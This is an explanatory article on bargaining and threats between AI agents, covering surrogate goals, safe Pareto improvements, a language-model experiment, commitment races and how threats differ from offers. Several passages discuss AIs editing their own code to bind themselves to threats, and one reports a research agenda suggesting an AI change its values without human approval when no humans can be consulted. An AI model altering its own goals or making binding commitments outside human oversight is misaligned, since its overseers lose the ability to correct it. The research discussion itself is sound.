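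Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that the altered agent would be unstable. Once it really cares about the sphere, it has the same reason as before to protect itself with another surrogate, or to stop caring about spheres so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats to make the sphere as if they were serious.

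### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI changes how agents bargain so that everyone does at least as well as they would have without the change, however the original bargaining would have turned out.

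In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand it. Either commission can send an army to back its demand, but if both do, a devastating war follows. Each could instead send only its leader, but an unarmed country would be open to invasion, so by default both commissions raise armies.

The two parliaments can agree to bar their commissions from raising armies and to instruct each commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, the leaders clash and nobody is hurt. Each parliament must make its instruction depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

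Formally, let Γ be the original game, Γ′ the altered one, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ. The altered game is an SPI if

*u*(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty,

where *u* measures the original players' utilities, not the ones they gave their representatives. The proof for the desert example needs two assumptions. The representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It does not need any estimate of how likely war was.

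An SPI therefore does not require the parties to agree on what is fair or who has the stronger bargaining position, whereas giving in just rarely enough requires a value for *F*. A coin toss seems fair in Chicken, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each driver may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither wants to toss a coin.

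Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an SPI for a slightly different version of Chicken. The second driver can also concede, which always gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, since swerving is always better for them, but it produces a larger total payoff than when one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The drivers first commit to actions and payments that depend on what they will write down, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve".

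| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second concedes and receives 3 from the first. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and no outcome is worse for either driver.

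To see how often SPIs are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random two-player games with three to nine options per player, 50,000 of each size. Letting the players pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable. Parties to an acausal threat cannot transfer anything directly, so they could pay each other only through acausal trade. Surrogate goals need no such payments, so they seem better suited to acausal threats.

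### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can follow a surrogate goal. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The agent should be as likely to give in to this threat as it originally was to the threat of rumours.

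The researchers compared four methods.

- **Simple prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples so that it responds to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones.
- **Three-step prompting** asks the model whether a text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation.
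- **Three-step prompting with a fine-tuned translator** works in the same way, but uses a model trained specifically for the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model responds without the information that the original threat was harmless. It might be less likely to give in if it had that information.

The tests used 101 threat scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, three-step prompting did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse.

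A surrogate goal should also leave other behaviour unchanged, so the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. Three-step prompting changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. Simple prompting changed them by just over 5% when the models could reason in writing before answering, and by more than 10% when they could not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall. That method also had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, whereas simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of them, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

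The experiment has several limitations. The models were already old when the study appeared, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024. When asked to translate threats, GPT-3.5 refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method. The agents could only give in or refuse, while a real target might call the police or make a counter-offer. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore had to write prompts that made the models' responses more varied and more sensible.

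The experiment also had no real threateners. It showed that a model can treat two kinds of threat almost alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless kind.

### Whether threateners would switch

A threatener will only switch to threatening the surrogate goal if it believes that the agent cares about it. People usually judge what an agent values by what it does. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that an agent that never spends anything on preventing platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them, but that spending resources just to convince people would be wasteful. He hopes that advanced AI systems could make their goals transparent instead. An acausal threatener must already have a detailed model of its target, so it might find the surrogate goal in that model. A threatener with a cruder model could miss it and threaten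 what the target really values.

If a threatener ignores the surrogate goal and threatens the original one, the agent responds as it would have without a surrogate. Baumann therefore thinks that having a surrogate does not make the result worse, but it also gives no protection against such a threatener.

Private information can also keep a threatener from switching. Suppose Alice knows that making the sphere would cost her $600, while Bob thinks it would cost $500. Threatening to make it would gain her only $200 on average, so she would stay with the button threat, which would gain her $250. Bob could guard against this by making his agent a little more willing to pay when she threatens to make the sphere. If the agent paid slightly more than 53% of the time, she would switch, but his average loss would rise from $500 to about $531. Baumann describes this as a trade-off, because the more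 Bob does to make sure threats are deflected, the weaker his bargaining position becomes.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) proposes the same kind of compensation. The target would treat a surrogate threat like an original threat that costs the threatener α times as much to carry out. An α slightly above 1 gives the threatener a small incentive to switch to surrogate threats, and a larger α can compensate it for the risk that the surrogate goal is not genuine.

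### Whether safety would encourage higher demands

Making conflict safer may encourage people to take more risks. Once Alice threatens to make the sphere, Bob wants his agent to always refuse, because paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him nothing. But if Alice expects him to give that instruction, the sphere is useless to her, so she goes back to the button. Similarly, if Aliceland and Bobbesia expect any clash to be harmless, each may tell its commission to demand more than it would have dared to before.

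DiGiovanni accepts that this could happen even if the SPI itself raises nobody's demands, because agents who expect an SPI to protect them may choose higher demands beforehand. He replies that other parties will agree to an SPI only if doing so does not encourage higher demands, and he considers two conditions they might impose.

- **Participation independence** means that an agent demands the same as it would have done if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
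- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent demands the same as it would have done if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would stay out. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the second is necessary.

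This is also why surrogate goals may have to come before any other bargaining decisions. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how to bargain, the agent will care what happens to the sphere and so have no reason to be reckless. But if Bob chooses the bargaining policy himself, he has good reason to be stubborn, because he knows that any threat will target the sphere, which he doesn't care about.

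### When each side would agree to take part

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if all parties adopt it, but one of them may do better by staying out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem for agents that bargain by submitting computer programs that can respond to each other. They propose "renegotiation", in which each program makes its usual demand and looks for a less damaging outcome only if the demands conflict.

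DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, each AI makes the same demand as before, but when the demands conflict, each proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices. The fight may still be terrible, but both prefer it to the device.

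The second AI might instead stay out of the arrangement and bargain more aggressively, hoping to exploit an opponent that is willing to renegotiate. The agenda proposes offering the safer outcome only to agents that do not do this, which removes the incentive to bargain harder. DiGiovanni admits that this depends on what agents believe about those who stay out, and that an agent might base its demands on something as crude as whether its opponent uses SPIs.

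The parties may also disagree about which SPI to use, which would bring back the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments, which made SPIs more common in their random games, also tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve the problem with an SPI that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. Their result assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each would have responded to different commitments. An acausal threatener and its target would have to learn this from their models of each other.

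The agenda expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but warns that earlier AIs or their developers could make this impossible by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult any humans. The agenda also includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs later, including when a user asks for such a commitment.

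## Whether threateners can ignore a policy of refusal

A target refuses threats so that threateners will foresee the refusal and make no threats. By the same reasoning, a threatener can resolve to make its threat regardless of the target's policy, so that targets will foresee this and give in. This is the main objection to all three refusal policies.

### The boss visits the hypnotist

Later in the story of the mayor and the hypnotist, the mayor livestreams the session. Everyone then knows that threats can no longer succeed, so the would-be threateners give up.

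This works so well that every new mayor does it. The next candidate knows that the crime boss has damaging secrets but isn't worried, and plans to see the hypnotist on the first day in office. On election night, a video arrives that shows the boss being told under hypnosis to threaten the new mayor even if the mayor can no longer give in.

The mayor's hypnosis removes the column of the payoff table in which the mayor gives in, and the boss's hypnosis removes the row in which the boss makes no threat.

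| Who sees the hypnotist | Outcomes that remain (mayor, boss) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor first | Threat refused (−100, −1) or no threat (0, 0) | The boss makes no threat |
| Boss first | Threat succeeds (−10, +20) or threat refused (−100, −1) | The mayor gives in |
| Both, neither knowing about the other | Threat refused (−100, −1) | The mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1 |

Once the boss has bound himself, the mayor's planned hypnosis would only guarantee a loss of 100.

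Agents that can commit without a hypnotist have the same problem. An updateless mayor acts as if the mayor had committed before the boss did, but an updateless boss can act as if he had committed even earlier. The mayor could resolve to ignore any resolution to ignore refusals, the boss could resolve to ignore that, and so on indefinitely. Either side can also choose to stay ignorant. Future mayors could resolve never to open a video from the boss, and the boss could resolve never to watch a mayor's livestream.

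Readers on LessWrong debated the same point when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written on decision theory, described a baron who threatens to reveal a countess's secret unless she pays. One reader argued that whoever commits first wins. If the baron has already committed to his threat, the countess gains nothing by committing afterwards. If all commitments are public, a countess who receives a threat can infer that she did not commit in time.

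Another reader replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation. The agent can reveal this to others but can't change it. A third reader thought that the countess should act as if she had committed whenever she wishes she had. The baron would read this in her code and see no point in binding himself. But this assumes that the baron's decision depends on what he reads, and his own code may make him threaten her regardless.

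Modelling the threatener and the target as two programs that each output 0 or 1 makes the symmetry between them easier to see. A program that always gives the same output can exploit one that adapts to it, whichever of them represents the threatener. If each program runs the other first and then adapts, neither ever finishes. A proof from this structure alone that targets can always protect themselves would, with the labels swapped, also prove that threateners can always succeed. An argument for refusal therefore has to use something else, such as the payoffs or what each side believes about the other.

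### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

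An agent can be "first" even if it acts later in time. Each agent learns about the other through its own reasoning, and it can give way only to commitments it has already learned about. Suppose a mayor today works out in detail what a crime boss in a distant galaxy will do a thousand years from now, and the boss will bind himself without ever having thought about the mayor. The boss is first in the relevant sense, because the mayor's choice depends on his and his does not depend on the mayor's.

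This puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought for long. The more an agent works out about others, the more of their commitments it has to take into account. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents cannot bluff and many others may be observing their thoughts. He thinks becoming updateless does not avoid the race, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

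His main example shows how refusal can go wrong. Two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

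The two solutions can differ considerably. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that split maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 66.7 and the second about 33.3, which is two thirds of the most each could have used. If each AI insists on the solution that gives it more, their demands total 116.7 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

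Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs may not avoid bad commitments, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, though they would benefit collectively from learning more first. They may therefore commit while they are less wise than they will later become. In response to the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, he says that an AI could bind itself by editing its own code, which humans cannot do. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

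Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. The AIs in his example also know very little about each other when they commit, and they might do better if they could make their commitments depend on what they learned later.

### Two updateless agents in a game of Chicken

DiGiovanni considers this possibility in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He accepts that an updateless agent might avoid commitments that are merely foolish. For example, an agent that never considered some other fair way to divide a resource could still adopt it later, if a wiser version of its past self would have wanted that. But an updateless agent also avoids responding to any information that would weaken its bargaining position, most importantly the other side's demands. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken where they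 choose simultaneously.

The earlier version of Chicken, with 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for the reverse and −100 for a crash, shows how they can collide. If *s* is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight is better when

5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) > −(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* > 99/104, or about 95.2%.

If each driver is 96% sure that the other will swerve, both go straight and crash, even though each made the best choice given what they believed.

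The crime boss needs far less confidence than the drivers do. His threshold is still 4.8%, so committing to make the threat is worthwhile for him if he thinks it is more likely than that to work.

Soto's point that agents with different starting beliefs may clash holds even if both reason without mistakes. Suppose the mayor believes that only 2% of bosses would make a threat regardless of the mayor's policy. The mayor then expects to lose 2 on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so adopts a policy of refusal. Suppose also that the boss believes 10% of mayors would give in to a boss who has bound himself. He expects to gain an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1, by binding himself, so he does. The mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1. Either could have prevented this by finding out more about the other before choosing, but would then have been open to the other's influence.

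### Why neither side wants to look

DiGiovanni explains this reluctance in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026). Two AIs, again called Alice and Bob, want to divide a resource. Each bargains through a program that can respond to the other's program, so neither has to make a rigid demand. Bob can try to avoid incompatible demands in three ways.

1. **He can read Alice's program before choosing his own.** But Alice may have included a clause that demands more if he looks, because a Bob who looks is probably a Bob who will adjust to what he finds.
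2. **He can choose without looking, but write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict.** Alice has a reason to demand more from any program of this kind.
3. **He can rely on Alice to reason as he does.** If their decision procedures are similar enough, each can treat its own fair demand as settling what the other will demand. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

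Bob may prefer to commit blindly to a firm demand, depending on his beliefs and how bad a conflict would be for him. DiGiovanni claims that the ability to make flexible commitments does not guarantee that two agents will avoid conflict. He does not claim that conflict is inevitable, or even that risking it is rational.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that avoids learning about the other side until it can make the commitment it wants. This shows the other side that an early, aggressive commitment cannot influence it. But the other side may do the same for the same reason, and then neither learns about the other's commitment until it is too late. A target that refuses to model extortioners faces this danger if the extortioners also refuse to model their targets.

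Even a short delay in verifying commitments can leave two parties locked into incompatible demands. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if it discovered a clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

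### What unresponsive threateners cost

The mayor can still do well by refusing if few bosses ignore refusals. If a share *q* of bosses ignore them, a mayor who refuses loses an average of 100*q*, so refusing is better than always giving in only when *q* is below 10%. The same limit applies to a mayor who stays ignorant of threats.

In general, if giving in costs *C* and the penalty costs *D*, refusal is better as long as *q* is below *C*/*D*. In mechanical blackmail, where the agent can pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, the limit on *q* is 0.1%. For Schwarz's $1 demand, it is 0.001% if ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. Small demands backed by severe penalties are again the hardest to refuse.

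If the mayor gave in only to bosses who prove they are unresponsive, the mayor's average loss would fall to 10*q*. But the exception gives other bosses a reason to fake the proof, or even to become unresponsive themselves. If it raises the unresponsive share from *q* to *q*′, the mayor loses 10*q*′ on average, which is worse than always refusing once *q*′ is more than ten times *q*. If 2% of bosses would have been unresponsive anyway, the exception is worthwhile only if the share stays below 20%. Any boss who knows about the exception and can bind himself will do so, since that would guarantee him a gain of 20.

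In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin tries to avoid this by considering how a threatener became unresponsive. A sensible agent might swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but it does not swerve for an agent that turned itself into a boulder because it expected others to swerve. The mayor would then give in only to bosses who would have been unresponsive even if no mayor ever gave in. That keeps *q*′ equal to *q*, provided the mayor can tell the two kinds of boss apart. An acausal target would have to infer the threatener's history from its model of the threatener.

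### Who might be unresponsive

Spiteful threateners want to harm the target as an end in itself, so they lose nothing when a threat fails and may even be pleased. Others are mistaken about the target. A boss who wrongly thinks the mayor will give in makes a threat he would not have made had he known better. A threatener may also have committed itself long ago, when it expected more compliant targets, and be unable to reverse the commitment now.

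A policy of refusal is less clearly effective against threateners that lose little by carrying out their threats. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice needs at least a one in three chance that Bob will pay. If pressing the button cost her only $10 instead of $500, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Bob could then deter her only by making her more than 99% sure that he would refuse, so in practice she might behave much like an unresponsive threatener.

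Nobody has data on how common any of these are among acausal threateners. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a narrower range of agents will accept them than fair demands, which makes them riskier. But he thinks possible minds vary too much for us to be confident that every powerful AI would find the risk of conflict too great. If the threatened penalty is severe, even a small share of AIs willing to take that risk could make refusal the worse policy.

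### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Replying in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In the $10 ultimatum game, he would accept unfair splits just rarely enough to make offering them unprofitable, and the other player can't avoid this by committing earlier. He first developed his decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

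DiGiovanni thinks this reply solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the same fair policy, or if the opponent chooses its policy as the best response to the fair one. But an agent with a fair policy deliberately avoids adjusting to its opponent, so it can't be confident that its opponent will adjust to it.

In the same discussion, Soto described an opponent who uses Yudkowsky's method against him. This opponent checks what its counterpart considers fair and punishes any difference from its own, far more selfish standard. A counterpart that adjusted would adopt that standard. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse any offer below $9 from someone who played like that, and the opponent would have to accept the result. Soto pointed out that Yudkowsky would also lose, getting nothing instead of the $1 on offer.

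Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair and then, if necessary, proposes a series of others that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If both do this, they should meet in the middle. Some value is lost, but neither side gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness. This might save the two AIs that disagreed over energy.

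In DiGiovanni's objection, an AI called Clippy is confident that its opponent will back down and doesn't think conflict would be very bad for it. Clippy opts out of this procedure because it worries that agreeing would make its opponent bolder, since the opponent would no longer fear conflict. The opponent could promise not to become bolder, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had stayed out. Safe Pareto improvements, which make conflict less harmful without requiring agreement on fairness, raise similar questions about who will take part.

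Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find some way to coordinate because they can solve problems that seem impossible to humans. Soto thinks this reasoning holds for tasks whose difficulty stays fixed as the agent becomes more capable, such as beating a human at the board game Go. Avoiding conflict may be more like beating a copy of oneself at Go. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but they can also find better ways to gain a slightly larger share.

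Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not derived a solution from first principles and was describing properties a solution ought to have. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such situations well. He was more worried that people would build AIs that were not rational in this sense, or that AIs would make dangerous commitments early on, when they were less capable.

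### Is there really a hurry?

An April 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to rush to commit. It can think about what to commit to for as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating the other side and doesn't use so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it. The post also argues that agents simple enough to commit at once would either have no power or have been created by something more intelligent, in which case the AI would bargain with the creator.

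The post also proposes a commitment that limits the damage if two demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each first takes 50%. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The final share *x* satisfies

*x* = 49 − (51 − *x*)/2,

so each ends up with 47%. The excess demand of 2 points has cost them 6 points in total, but most of the pie survives. The second part of the punishment is there to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone timid, and would still have 49% if it met someone firm.

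Larger overlaps are much more destructive. If both sides demand *d* percent and each allows the other the rest, the same rule leaves each with 200 − 3*d* percent. The two AIs that locked in demands of 60% would keep only 20% each, and at two thirds or more they would keep nothing. The rule therefore works well only if the two sides make similar guesses about what the other will accept. The post predicts that superintelligent agents will do this, but Soto and DiGiovanni doubt it.

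The post's writer soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately before they had committed. Three days later, the writer reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could make an exception for opponents that had bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. Giving in to them would seem to do less harm than fighting, and it would not encourage anyone else to bind themselves. But if agents generally made this exception, they would benefit from binding themselves without thinking about others after all.

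Another participant replied that refusing an agent that has bound itself punishes its earlier decision to do so, even if the agent can no longer change its mind. If most such agents had bound themselves to gain an advantage, it would make sense to suspect all of them. The post's writer came to think that this might work even when the threatener is too simple to simulate its target, because a complex target may make its decisions with simpler reasoning that the threatener can imagine. The writer still thought the proposed rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

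### Norms among many parties

Two agents may have no way to decide who goes first, but other parties can affect whether threats are worthwhile. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is possible, thinks that people pay too much attention to deals between two agents who simulate each other. He proposes an alternative called acausal normalcy, in which civilisations that cannot contact one another work out which norms most of them could accept. They might enforce some of these norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch expects respect for boundaries, such as not invading another civilisation's surroundings without its consent, to be among the most widely accepted norms.

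The crime boss shows how this could discourage threats. Suppose that other parties withhold trade worth 10 from any boss who makes a threat, whether or not it succeeds. The threat then pays only when

20*p* − (1 − *p*) − 10 > 0,

so the probability *p* that the mayor gives in must be above 11/21, or about 52%, instead of 4.8%. If they withhold trade worth 20, threatening does not pay even if the mayor is certain to give in.

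Critch also argues that agents can settle on a norm without simulating one another endlessly, as the two programs that each ran the other would have done. He uses a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group follows the norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the members are disposed to follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true, which is written □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. A six-line proof then shows that they all follow the norm.

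1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well.
2. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is provable, which means that □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Line 4 has just been proved, so □(□*x* → *x*).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give *x*.

The lemma holds whatever statement *x* stands for, so it doesn't favour norms against threats over any others. The parties must already be disposed to support such a norm, and threateners have an obvious reason not to be. One reader suggested that the more powerful an agent is, the less it needs anyone's cooperation, although even a powerful agent may be unsure whether something stronger exists. Critch himself doubts that these norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. An embargo also doesn't affect a threatener that committed itself without considering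 the consequences.

### What the threatener believed beforehand

In 2026, Samin and DiGiovanni argued over this last difficulty in the comments on DiGiovanni's research agenda. Samin expected capable agents that use logical decision theories to solve bargaining problems straightforwardly, and pointed to his essay's recommended policy of giving in just rarely enough. He therefore doubted that such agents would need safe Pareto improvements.

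DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that it would be irrational for a threatener to threaten a target whose policy it knows. The threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the target to have a different policy, and the target's actual policy can no longer influence it. It could have had good grounds for that expectation, and it may have avoided checking so as not to weaken its own position.

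In the example of the boss and the mayor, a small chance of success is enough for this to happen. If the boss thought there was a 6% chance that the mayor would give in, binding himself was worth an average of 0.06 × 20 − 0.94, or 0.26. Binding himself was therefore not an obvious mistake, even if the mayor was certain to refuse. Under Samin's distinction between natural and self-made boulders, the mayor should refuse him, because he bound himself in the hope of winning. If enough mayors are known to follow that rule, fewer bosses will bind themselves in future. But this boss has already bound himself, based on what he believed at the time, so the mayor still loses 100.

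The disagreement is therefore partly about how well agents can predict one another before they commit. If threateners usually know their targets' policies in advance, very few will make a threat that is bound to fail. If they have to guess, some will guess wrong, and a policy of refusal protects a target only to the extent that threateners expect the target to refuse.

### What would break the symmetry

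Cooperation among targets could make refusal the better policy. Suppose a boss has to bind himself before he knows who the next mayor will be. He benefits from binding himself if more than 1 in 21 mayors would give in to a boss who has done so. One mayor hardly affects that share, so a mayor who thinks only of the current case does best to give in, losing 10 instead of 100. But if even 5% of mayors do this, every boss has a reason to bind himself. If all the mayors refused, and the bosses expected it, no boss would bind himself. Targets who reason alike might all refuse without communicating, because each can expect the others to make the same choice.

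Kokotajlo sees some grounds for optimism in how agents come about. Evolution and culture have given humans many defences against exploitation, such as pride and ideas of fairness, and agents with similar histories may have similar defences. In a world full of such agents, bullying mostly wastes resources and may lead others to join forces against the bully. Fair demands are also easier for strangers to agree on.

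Wei Dai was less optimistic about humans. He pointed out that many people give in to threats backed by nothing, such as the threat of hell, and that governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. If AIs learn how to respond to threats from humans, or leave such decisions to them, a large share of targets may give in. That would give threateners a good reason to commit themselves before they look at any particular target.

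The payoffs can also favour the threatener. If the mayor and the boss both hold firm, the mayor loses a hundred times as much as the boss. Caution could favour either side, because a cautious boss makes no threat but a cautious mayor gives in. The mayor's position would improve if the boss lost more from a failed threat. If he lost 100 instead of 1, it would make sense for him to bind himself only if he thought the mayor was more than 83% likely to give in.

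## Telling threats from offers, promises and natural dangers

A policy of refusing threats needs a test for recognising them, and the example has so far assumed that the mayor can always do this. If the test is too broad, he will turn down good trades and fight over reasonable demands, but if it is too narrow, the crime boss can get around the policy by rewording his letter.

Four cases show how hard it is to find a good test.

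- A robber demands a wallet at gunpoint.
- A lender will repossess a house unless the borrower keeps up the payments.
- A state will imprison people who commit crimes.
- A union will strike unless a company raises wages.

A robber and a lender will each do something unwelcome to people who don't do what they want. Yet few people who would admire someone for standing up to a robber would advise a borrower to stop repaying a loan.

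### Threats, offers and promises

Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison, and choosing one causes most of the difficulty.

A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain. Schelling says a bargain needs one whenever either side would be tempted to cheat. Companies value the right to be sued, for example, because nobody would lend to them without it. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but not do so because nothing would make the prisoner keep the promise. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then reveal it if the prisoner talks.

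A threat works only together with a promise, as Myerson (2018) points out in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*. A robber's victim must believe both that the robber will shoot if he doesn't get the wallet and that he won't if he does. The robber can therefore phrase his demand as an offer to spare the victim's life, so the wording doesn't show whether it is a threat or an offer.

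What sounds like a threat may only be a warning. Suppose a company tells a supplier that it will stop buying next month unless the price falls by 5%. If the company has found a cheaper seller, it is giving a warning that the supplier should be glad to have. If it has no other seller and hopes it never has to follow through, it is making a threat.

### Comparing with doing nothing

The simplest test compares the target's options with a default in which the other party does nothing. The other party is making a threat if it leaves the target with only options that are worse than the default, and an offer if the target can do better than the default by agreeing.

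*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an Alignment Forum post, turns this into a set of conditions for extortion. The threatener must do best if the target surrenders, and the target must do worse by surrendering than under the default. Carrying out the threat must leave both of them worse off than the default, and the threatener worse off than if it backed down. The crime boss meets all these conditions, but a trader who threatens to walk away from a deal does not, because walking away only returns both sides to the default.

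The robber is clearly making a threat, since by default he would have walked past. The lender is harder to classify because the default depends on when the lender starts doing nothing. If the lender does nothing from today, the borrower keeps the house without paying for it, so repossession is a threat. If the lender had done nothing from the beginning, there would have been no loan and probably no house. The state is making a threat, because the criminal would stay free if it did nothing. For the union, doing nothing could mean that its members keep working at the old wage or that they stay at home. A strike is worse for the company than the default only if the default is that they keep working.

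People often argue about the default because they gain from moving it. When management wants to cut pay, the union may say that the company has always paid decently, and management may reply that the company has always made a profit. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought it normal for a country to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

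Philosophers have tried to settle the matter with better baselines. Kiener describes the two that Robert Nozick proposed in 1969: what would normally happen and what morality requires. They give different answers when a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day not to, if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. Nozick resolved this by using whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

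If a target judged proposals only against the normal course of events, a threatener could exploit it by hurting it regularly and then offering to stop. The moral baseline avoids this and also gives intuitive answers about the robber and the lender. But refusing is meant to change what threateners do, and people with a just cause respond to incentives too. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the baseline, although they demanded fair treatment.

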